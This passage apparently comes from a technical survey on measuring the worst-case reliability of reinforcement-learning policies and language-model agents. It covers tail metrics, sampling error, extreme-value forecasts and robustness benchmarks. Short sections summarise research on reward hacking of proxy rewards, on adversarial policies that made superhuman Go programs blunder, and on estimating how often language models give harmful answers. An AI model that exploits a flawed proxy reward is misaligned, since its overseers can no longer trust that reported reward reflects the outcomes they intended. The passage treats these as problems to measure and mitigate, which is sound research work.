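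Dong and colleagues propose a cruder form of weighting for learned adversaries. They train a group of adversaries and average the robot's return over the worst few. The user chooses the size of both groups, which is easier than assigning probabilities to environments. But the worst three adversaries out of ten don't represent the worst 30% of conditions the robot will meet.

### Mixing the mean and the tail

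Another compromise adds the mean back to CVaR:

$$\omega \cdot \text{mean} + (1-\omega)\cdot \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$$

Moghimi and Ku include this formula in a family of scores for run returns. CVaR ignores success outside the tail, and including the mean restores some credit for it. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same kind of mixture to environments by combining the mean and the CVaR of a policy's expected return over the possible models.

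The user has to choose both ω and the tail fraction α. The weight ω sets how much mean the user will give up for one more point of CVaR, which is $(1-\omega)/\omega$ points, or a third of a point at ω = 0.75. The tail fraction α sets which environments count as bad. In the invented table with α = 0.2, B scores highest for ω below about 0.32, C from there up to 0.75, and A above that. With α = 0.4, B never scores highest, because C has both a higher mean and a higher CVaR.

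Some users may find it easier to limit how far return can fall in the worst case than to decide how much average return to trade for worst-case return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the nominal return while capping the gap between it and the worst-case return, for example at 10% of the nominal return. The paper deals with attacks on the agent, but the same cap could apply when masses and frictions vary.

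However, a cap on the gap can reject a policy that is better in both environments. B earns 50 in the nominal environment and 30 in the worst, so it just meets a cap of 40%. A policy that earned 100 and 50 would fail because its gap is 50%. Requiring a minimum worst-case return instead avoids this problem, but the user then has to know what minimum is acceptable and whether any policy can reach it.

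## How well does the worst tested environment estimate the true worst case?

To find out whether a policy meets a required minimum, a tester has to run it, usually in only some of the environments in the set. The lowest average return in the test (the tested minimum) can differ from the true worst case for two reasons. If the test misses the bad environments, the tested minimum is too high. If a few unlucky runs drag down one environment's average, it is too low. (Environments outside the set are a separate problem.)

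### Missed environments

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of environments and the tester draws $n$ environments at random. The chance of missing every failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the failure rate $p$ is 1%, a test of 100 environments has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The tester needs 299 environments for a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan, 2024) mentions an approximation called the rule of three. If $K$ tests find no failures and $K$ is at least 30, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/K$.

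Similar reasoning applies to the many policies that have no sharp line between success and failure. If we ignore noise, on average $1/(n+1)$ of the set is worse than the worst of $n$ random environments. The lowest return in 100 random environments is therefore more like an estimate of the 1st percentile than of the true worst case, and it doesn't show how far returns fall below that point.

A policy that rarely fails needs a very large test to reveal a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stay standing from random starting poses. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a typical trained agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

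A grid is the usual alternative to random draws, but ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 environments, and ten for each of six make a million. A grid can also miss large regions of failure. If it uses ten evenly spaced values of body mass, it would miss a policy's failures between two neighbouring values. Those failures could cover 11% of the set, and 1,000 random draws would almost certainly find them. But a grid that includes the end points always tests the corners, such as the heaviest body on the most slippery floor. If three parameters vary, 1,000 random draws have only a 12% chance of landing within 5% of a given corner on all three.

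### Unlucky averages

Random variation can make the lowest average return much lower than the true worst case, even when no environment is worse than the others. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 100 in each of 100 environments, and its return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 50. If the tester runs it five times in each environment, each average has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{5}$, or about 22.4. The lowest of 100 independent normal values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected minimum is about 100 − 2.5 × 22.4 = 44, while the true worst case is 100.

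The table gives the expected minimum for the same policy in tests of other sizes.

| Runs per environment | 10 environments | 100 environments | 1,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 44 | 28 |
| 20 | 83 | 72 | 64 |
| 100 | 92 | 87 | 84 |

The error also depends on how much the policy's returns vary within an environment. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 50, the expected minimum in the top right cell would be about 86 instead of 28. In theory this variation doesn't affect a worst-case score, but it lowers a tested minimum, sometimes by a lot. *RRLS* uses 1,000 environments with five runs each, so part of a method's lead there could come from less variable returns rather than better expected returns.

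Such differences in steadiness can be large. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) ran each trained policy 256 times and measured the median distance between a run's return and the policy's median return. On Ant with noisy actions, this distance was 119 for policies trained with SAC but only 0.9 for those trained with evolution strategies, which search by making random changes to the policy's weights. If the returns were normally distributed, noise alone would lower the minimum in a test like the one in *RRLS* by about 256 for SAC and 2 for evolution strategies.

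Noise can also make the wrong environment look worst. Suppose one of the 100 environments has an expected return of 60 and the other 99 have expected returns of 100. With five runs each, the bad environment scores lowest only about a quarter of the time, so an engineer who investigates the lowest result will usually be looking at an environment where nothing is wrong.

### Comparing two minima

Testing more environments lowers the expected minimum because the test includes more of the bad environments and because at least one average is more likely to be low by chance. The same policy might have a minimum of 66 across ten environments and 44 across 100. Published minima are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same environments and the same number of runs in each.

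A larger test can also separate systems that seemed equal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

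The simplest remedy is a fixed test set. In *RRLS*, Zouitine and colleagues supply a default list of test environments with each parameter range, so that every policy is tested on the same ones. This doesn't remove either error, though. Policies fail in different places, so a fixed grid may miss one policy's failures and catch another's, and steadier policies still keep their advantage.

The tester can rerun the worst-scoring environment on fresh random seeds and score only the new runs, so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't lower the score. In the example with 100 equally good environments, the fresh runs would average about 100 instead of 44. The score can still be too high, because the environment picked may not be the worst one. With one bad environment at 60, the fresh score would average about 90.

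Re-running several of the lowest-scoring environments is better. The ten lowest would include the bad one about 70% of the time, and 100 fresh runs in each would make it stand out. That takes 1,000 extra runs, twice as many as the original test.

### Five data points

CVaR may not be much easier to estimate than the worst case, even though it averages over several bad environments. At α = 5%, a test of 100 environments leaves only five data points. Suppose a policy earns 0 in 1% of environments and 100 in the rest, so its true CVaR is 80. The tester draws 100 environments at random and measures each one exactly.

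| Bad environments in the test | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 80 |
| 2 | 18% | 60 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 40 or less |

Two testers could easily report scores of 100 and 60 for the same policy. The error is smaller when returns vary smoothly. If expected returns follow a normal distribution across environments, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many environments at α = 5% and about 21 times as many at α = 1%.

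Noise lowers the CVaR estimate too. With 100 equally good environments and five runs in each, the expected estimate is about 55 when the true value is 100. With 1,000 environments it is only slightly lower, at about 54, while the expected minimum drops from 44 to 28. So CVaR is much easier than the minimum to compare between tests of different sizes, as long as the number of runs per environment is the same.

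Chan and colleagues offer tools for judging whether a difference in such scores is real. Their metrics cover variation across runs of a finished policy, across repeated training runs, and over time within a training run. For variation within a training run, they calculate two CVaRs. One uses the changes between successive evaluations, which catches sudden drops. The other uses the gap between current performance and the best so far, which also catches slow declines.

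One way to compare algorithms across several tasks is to rank them on each task and average the ranks. Error bars come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the training runs with replacement and recalculating the ranks each time. Bootstrapping would work badly for a minimum, because about 63% of resamples contain the lowest observed value and none contains anything lower. A permutation test then compares two algorithms by pooling their runs, splitting the pool at random many times, and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the real one.

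A permutation test needs enough runs. With three training runs per algorithm on a single task, there are only 20 ways to split the six results between the two algorithms, so even the most extreme difference would occur by chance 10% of the time, counting both directions. With five runs per algorithm, it would occur 0.8% of the time.

"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" tested five algorithms on simulated robots and four on Atari games, and found that those with the best median performance weren't always the most reliable. It also recommends that researchers report and hold constant anything that affects the evaluation, including the number of runs and the random seeds.

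Measuring risk separately from spread matters because the usual measures of spread ignore rare failures. Flageat and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. If the superb breakfasts are all equally good, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is zero, and so is the median distance they recommend. By both measures, the robot would be perfectly consistent. CVaR at α = 5% would capture the failures because it averages the worst 5% of mornings, all of which have burnt eggs.

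### Searching for failures

Most random tests of a good agent use environments where it does fine. Uesato and colleagues avoid these runs by training a neural network to predict where the agent will fail. A good agent produces almost no failures to learn from, so they train the network on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The network also receives the stage of training as an input.

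The search for a failure draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The starting conditions are poses for the humanoid and track shapes for a simulated car, so each one can count as an environment. The table gives the number of episodes needed. The first two rows are medians over five agents. An estimate of the failure rate counts as good if it is within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

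| Task | Method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | Guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, so Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling for the last row, which tests risky conditions more often than they occur and gives those results less weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of floors are icy but the tester makes half of the 100 test floors icy. Each result on ice gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the robot falls on ten of the 50 icy floors and nowhere else, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.2%, which is correct for a robot that falls on a fifth of icy floors.

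Guided tests also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked by their results. Selecting by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as robust as selecting by random testing would.

This assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the network will steer tests away from it and the estimate will often be too low. Running random tests alongside the guided ones gives some protection and at most doubles the amount of testing.

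If failures come in degrees, a tester can approach them in stages without any weaker agents. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for language models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers:

1. Draw a batch of random prompts and score each answer for severity.
2. Keep the worst fraction, say a tenth, and use its mildest score as a threshold.
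3. Make small random changes to those prompts to get a new batch, accepting only changes that keep the score beyond the threshold.
4. Repeat until enough answers reach the severity of interest, then multiply the fractions together.

If two rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the next batch reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that cause harm, finds severe failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are. However, the method's prompts come from an artificial distribution over strings of tokens, so Eshra and colleagues use the probabilities to compare models under common conditions, not to estimate how often failures happen in use.

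Importance sampling can also reduce the number of runs needed within a single environment. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They alter the model's internal activations to make harm more likely, sample answers from the altered model, and reweight them to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The tester needs access to the model's internals, and the altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could.

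### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value theory estimates how bad the unseen environments are from the shape of the tail that the tester did see. One common method sets a low threshold on returns and looks only at the environments below it. Let $t$ be the shortfall below the threshold. Under mild conditions, if the threshold is extreme enough, the share of these environments with a shortfall greater than $t$ is approximately

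$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi t}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the shortfall can't exceed $\sigma/|\xi|$, so the data imply a definite worst case. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes $e^{-t/\sigma}$, and if ξ is positive the tail is heavier still.

The forecast depends heavily on ξ. With σ = 10, only one in 10,000 of these environments has a shortfall above about 20 if ξ = −0.5, 92 if ξ = 0, or 1,980 if ξ = 0.5. Estimating ξ well requires many extreme values, but a threshold that includes more data also includes ordinary results that don't follow the formula.

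Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan tested this approach on computing times, where the worst case is the longest time. In one example, they used 419 response times from a mock social network to forecast the longest in the next 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The forecasts were 16.0, 16.3, 16.5 and 16.9 seconds, and the actual times were 16.7, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.2. All four forecasts were too low, but the actual times fell within the 95% intervals (the first right at the edge). The researchers judged the forecasts accurate in 57% of cases for the training times of popular machine-learning algorithms.

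Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the idea to harmful answers. Each prompt corresponds to an environment, and the probability $p$ that the model gives a specific harmful answer corresponds to a loss averaged over runs. They convert $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

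For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 1.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 3.6%. These probabilities have scores of −1.5 and −1.2, so the score rises by 0.3 each time prompts become ten times rarer. The line predicts a score of −0.6 for one prompt in 100,000, or a probability of about 16%.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

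In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that these forecasts assume that the tail stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst results. When they used toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each dangerous substance in a single way, while real prompts are more varied.

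Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on a reinforcement learning agent that has to reach a goal in a gridworld. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three. A line fitted to results from layouts without traps can't predict how the agent will perform in layouts with them, so extrapolation misses the worst case when the test doesn't include those layouts, as the plain minimum does.

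Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the agent to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the worst results in a larger sample. On new layouts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and the worst regret by a factor of 3.5. Ordinary training for higher return cut the squared error about as much, by a factor of 15. But when they also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the squared error fell by a factor of 52 with their method and 26 with ordinary training.

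Noise is another problem for robots. In the gridworld and in most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the researchers could calculate each score exactly. With only five runs per environment, a robot's most extreme scores would partly reflect bad luck, and the fitted line would carry that error into the forecast.

### A certificate for the next environment

A tester may not need to know the true worst case. It may be enough to know how likely a new environment is to be worse than everything in the test. Suppose that $N$ test environments come independently from the same distribution as future ones, and that the tester knows the policy's expected return in each. Then, with confidence $1-\eta$, at most a share ε of the distribution is worse than the tested minimum, where

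$$(1-\varepsilon)^N = \eta.$$

This is the formula for missed environments again. With 300 environments and 99% confidence, ε is 1.5%.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the result to the case where the tester must estimate the returns. They train a policy on one group of environments and keep a second group for verification. In each verification environment, they use sample runs to put an interval around every unknown transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with probability 99.99%. The policy's worst performance within those intervals is a lower bound for that environment, and the lowest of these bounds is the guaranteed performance.

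With 300 environments, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong. The proof allows for a few wrong bounds, which raises ε from 1.5% to 2.7%.

In one of their benchmarks, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in conditions described by 15 parameters. The guaranteed performance is a 71.0% chance of success, just below the true minimum of 71.1% over the verification environments. So, with 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new conditions give the drone less than a 71.0% chance. The actual share was about 0.3%, and it ranged from 0.2% to 0.5% across the six benchmarks. The bound ε doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas a grid with only two values per parameter would need 32,768 environments for this drone.

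The tester can also discard the worst few results, which may raise the guaranteed performance but increases ε. Discarding the results from the worst five of the 300 environments gives an ε of 5.2%, and discarding the worst ten gives 7.5%.

These certificates can take a lot of simulation, and Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million runs in each environment. The verification environments also must play no part in choosing the policy. A developer who tests ten policies on the same 300 environments and keeps the best should divide η by ten, which raises ε from 1.5% to 2.3% even when the returns are known exactly. The certificate doesn't limit how badly the policy does in the environments it leaves uncovered, so a drone with an ε of 2.7% could still crash every time in one weather condition out of fifty.

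## Why can a worst-case score mislead about reliability in use?

Even if a tester knows a policy's exact worst-case score over a set of conditions, the score doesn't guarantee anything about conditions outside the set, or about harm that the reward doesn't count. The score can also understate how well the agent will do in use, if the set includes conditions that the agent will never meet.

### Conditions outside the set

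Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-Gymnasium*, complained that researchers often design robust policies for one type of uncertainty and test them in one-off environments. Some of the same researchers worked on *RobustRLlib*, a library of 23 algorithms: six standard ones, 15 robust ones and two that also impose safety limits. Its tests use 273 configurations, each changing something specific, such as gravity, sensor readings or the delay before the robot acts on a command.

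The largest comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the configurations, in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. The researchers train each policy, freeze it and run it at four levels of change. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body size or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. Scores run from 0, usually for a random policy, to 100 for a good one. The robust methods lead the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level but by only 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups get worse as the changes grow.

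Domain randomization may help to explain the shrinking lead. On the walking robots, it trained with factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so only the mildest level fell inside its training range. A worst-case score over that range could be exact and still not cover the other three levels. (The benchmark's scores are averages over configurations, so they don't show how much the lead in minimum return shrinks.)

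In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tested agents in environments outside the ranges they had been given. Their policies for a half-cheetah robot receive a range of plausible values for body mass, joint friction and joint failures as an input. In the tests, every value lay outside its range, up to twice as far from the centre as the edge. Robust policies that relied on the given ranges lost performance fastest. The paper's own method, SIRSA, which revises the range as the robot moves and then guards against the worst part of what remains, lost less.

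A method that revised its estimates without extra caution also performed better than the robust policies, which suggests that learning about the environment helped more than pessimism did. But an agent can't always learn safely. In another task, the agent was a moving point that could work out its speed after one step but could learn an obstacle's size only by touching it. The cautious method did better when the obstacle's size was unknown, and the method that only revised its estimates did better when the speed was unknown.

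### Delays, blur and several changes at once

A method built to withstand one kind of change can also do best on another, so its intended purpose is an incomplete guide for a tester choosing a robust method. *RobustRLlib* compares methods on 22 changes to a simulated hopper. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization, which targets changes in physics, did best on those changes and also on delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the robot's observations, did best on observation errors and also on errors in carrying out actions. Among the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, different ones led on different changes.

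The researchers conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict where it does best. The target is still somewhat informative, since both leaders named here did best on the changes they were designed for. But RARL also targets physics and didn't lead there. ATLA-SA's lead may partly reflect longer training, since it trained for about five million steps while most of its rivals trained for one or two million.

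Combined changes were much harder. The researchers took the strongest method of each kind, ATLA-SA and an offline method called RORL, and changed the hopper's friction, masses and motor strength together, with added pushes, noisy torques and delays. Most of the ranges were moderate, with masses, for example, between 0.81 and 1.17 times nominal. Both methods still scored less than half of their nominal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single type of change. A delay of just 8 or 16 milliseconds, with nothing else changed, lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Tests that vary only mass and friction would miss this effect.

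Both methods also fell below half on a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. That result is less informative about ordinary use because the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their nominal values.

Changes in what a robot sees can hurt its performance more than changes in physics. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, to put a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms. At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% when the images were blurry. A tester who varied only the physics would have judged it very robust.

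The size of a change doesn't reliably predict the damage either. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13%, while the strongest change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely lowered performance. Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration in simulation, so the 0.33 doesn't mean that the robot inserted the battery in a third of its attempts.

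### A drawer that opens at a cost

Even a set that includes every relevant condition is of limited use if the score measures the wrong thing. In another *RobustRLlib* task, a simulated Franka arm must pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres. The 14 test conditions were outside the training ranges, with changes such as a heavier cabinet or a longer delay. Policies trained with domain randomization and with SPiDR, one of the two safety methods, both succeeded about 99.6% of the time.

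The researchers also recorded a cost related to the arm's joint limits, with a budget for each episode. SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes and domain randomization in 0%. The gap is expected because only SPiDR's training included the cost. But no score based on success at opening the drawer would show it, whether the tester took the mean or the minimum.

In this case, the tester can easily fix the problem by also calculating the worst-case cost. The problem is harder to fix when nobody can list everything that matters.

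### When the reward is uncertain

Developers often train agents on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. An agent can exploit the difference, which is called reward hacking. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take the worst case over possible true rewards instead of over physical conditions. They include every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$, measured over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as the one already in use.

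Scale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of $\bar p$, its lowest possible average true reward is

$$r\,\bar p \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar p^{\,2}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's.

In an example with invented numbers, the reference policy divides its time equally among four activities. The proxy is 1 for the first two and −1 for the other two, and $r$ is 0.6.

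| Policy | Share of time on each activity | Average proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | Lowest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Single-minded | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 3 | −0.53 |

The last two policies have the same proxy reward, but that reward may be too high for the first activity and too low for the second. The mixed policy is safe from this error because the correlation fixes the average true reward of the two activities at 0.6. The policy that does only the first activity could turn out worse than the reference policy.

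Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this lowest value in five environments, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose management. Their policies had better worst cases than those from ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. In a second version, they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many far-fetched rewards. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

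Someone still has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do it. They tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. If $r$ is too low, the set is too broad and the policy may become overly cautious. The choice also affects the score directly, since raising $r$ from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the mixed policy's worst case from 0.6 to 0.9 without any change to the policy.

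The correlation also doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be in situations that never occur under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude runs that enter such situations from their worst-case scores, because one unfamiliar situation could make the score meaningless. They separately report how much time each policy spends in these situations. Readers need both numbers because unfamiliar situations are where an agent is likely to exploit a flawed proxy.

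According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026), searching a set of rewards is also difficult because many rewards in a typical set rank all policies in the same order. For instance, if two actions lead to the same next state, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 favour the same action as rewards of 0.5 and 0. A learned adversary can waste updates moving between such rewards and may stop before it finds a reward that is really worse for the agent, which would make the policy look more robust than it is.

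### Opponents that learn after the test

In a game, each opponent amounts to a separate environment. Unlike a slippery floor that a robot has to cross, an opponent can search for the agent's weaknesses, and someone can create a new opponent after the test is over.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

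The adversary lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by causing it to make serious blunders. A tester who chose the strongest available opponents would therefore have left the adversary out. Human experts later learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way without a computer's help.

Fixing one weakness didn't remove the others. The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo only when KataGo did little or no search. After blocking that attack with a hand-written rule, they trained a new adversary, which found a quite different weakness that it could exploit even when KataGo searched deeply.

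Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack:** KataGo's developer had added positions based on the attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. After more training, the adversary won 92% of games, and this extra training took only 8% of the computing spent on the defence.
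- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence:** after nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games against the attacks it had trained on. A newly trained adversary beat it 81% of the time, using less than 5% as much computing as the program's training.
- **A different kind of neural network:** the researchers built a new program of professional strength, and the same general type of attack beat it too.

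The defences helped somewhat. The adversary that won 81% of games won less often when the program searched for longer. Another adversary's win rate against the same program fell from 90% to 42% at the highest search setting tested, which is still high for an opponent that plays badly.

If opponents can adapt, an agent's lowest score against known opponents mainly measures its resistance to old attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest also measuring how much computing someone needs to train a successful adversary. This is more informative, but any measured figure is only an upper limit on the computing required, because a cleverer attacker might need less.

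### Legs heavier than the body

A worst-case score can also make an agent look less reliable than it is when the score comes from an implausible environment. In *RRLS*, the benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, the torso and both front legs of the simulated robot Ant can become implausibly heavy.

| Part of Ant | Nominal mass | Range | Heaviest, relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 9 times |
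| Front left leg | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 75 times |
| Front right leg | 0.06 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 50 times |

In one corner of this set, each front leg is 30 times as heavy as the torso. Heavy front legs are also common away from the corners. If the grid has ten evenly spaced values for each mass, including the end points, at least one front leg is five or more times its nominal mass in 990 of the 1,000 environments. By contrast, the half-cheetah's torso can be at most 10% heavier than nominal, but it can be as light as 1/64 of its nominal mass.

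If domain randomization's minimum score of 20 on Ant comes from a robot with enormous legs, that score is a poor guide to how the policy would handle a worn joint or a modest load. Extreme masses can still be useful as a stress test, or as a crude stand-in for faults the simulator can't represent, such as a jammed leg. But the tester should then present the result as a stress test, not an estimate of reliability.

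Training on too broad a set can also make the agent too cautious. Xie and colleagues describe a robot that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, while the farther one accepts all sizes. If the set includes large pegs, a cautious robot will always go to the farther box, even when every peg it handles is small.

In their simulated version of this task, EPOpt trained on the full range of conditions. A variant received a narrower range as an input and guarded only against the worst conditions within it. In new tests, the variant had a higher mean return (97 against 75) and a higher minimum (71 against 43). Excessive caution may explain only part of this gap. On the half-cheetah, EPOpt also did worse than the variant when both were tested on the full range (1,516 against 3,360), so its training there was probably just less effective.

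A tester who is unsure how far the set should extend can report the minimum at several distances from nominal, as ρ-robustness does. Readers can then ignore the distances they consider unrealistic.

### Tuning to a published test

The default test grid in *RRLS* covers the same parameter ranges that developers use for training, so a developer could try many training settings and keep the policy with the highest worst-case score on the grid. The design creates this risk, but that doesn't show that anyone has done it.

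Tuning on the published set can make a worst-case score misleading even if the score is exact. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies whose worst-case scores on the published set and in use are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The policy that scores best on the published set will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average there, but only about 0.9 above average in use. This gap grows as the developer tries more policies.

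Testing on conditions that played no part in training or selection helps protect against tuning. Xie and colleagues, for example, centre their test sets on parameter values that the agents haven't trained on. Drawing a new test set for every study would protect even better, but would make published minima hard to compare.

### Simulation and real machines

Measurements from a real robot can show whether a simulated test covers realistic conditions. For the task with the battery and the mouse, *RobustRLlib* used logs from the physical robot, which had a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. These values correspond to the second of the four test levels, so for these two factors, the mildest level is easier than the real robot's conditions and the two hardest levels are harsher.

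Logs from the robot are a better basis for choosing a test range than guesswork. If the robot's delay never exceeds the second level, a failure at the fourth shouldn't count against the policy. But the logs cover only one platform, and estimating the worst case over a whole fleet would require measurements from many robots, including old and badly maintained ones.

Even when the test conditions are realistic, the simulated score may not predict real performance, because the simulator may get contact, wear or camera images wrong. One could check this directly by ranking several policies by their simulated worst cases, then running them on real robots under matching conditions to see whether the ranking holds. The hardest conditions would be the most informative to include, but they are also the most likely to break the robot.

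## How is worst-case reliability measured for language-model agents?

A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads a request, calls a tool or clicks on a screen, reads the result and chooses its next step. Its working conditions can vary, though they don't include physical properties such as mass or friction. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database, and issues refunds or changes flights. The customer may phrase a request oddly, the database may return dates in a new format, or a tool may time out.

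For a language-model agent, an environment is a task plus a particular wording of the request, state and format of the tools, and pattern of faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) varied the wording, tools and faults one at a time. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, changed the names and formats that the tools use, and injected faults, such as failed authentication, with a probability of 20%.

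*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) also varies the customer's personality, using scores on five traits. For example, low agreeableness and high neuroticism produce a confrontational customer. On one customer-support task, the agent's pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks and four personalities, so a single failed run may explain the gap.

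An agent's worst-case score across different wordings of a request is only the worst score among the wordings that testers thought to try. Nobody can list every way to ask for a cancellation, or say which of two paraphrases is further from the original. Testers can limit friction to within 20% of its nominal value, but they have no similar scale for limiting changes in wording.

Results also vary by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed, which should remove the randomness, but rounding errors and changes in server load can still make runs differ.

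### Succeeding every time

The worst-case scores for robots average over runs in each environment, so they don't penalize variation between runs. Many tests of language-model agents use a much stricter measure, pass^k, which was introduced with τ-bench and is the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds.

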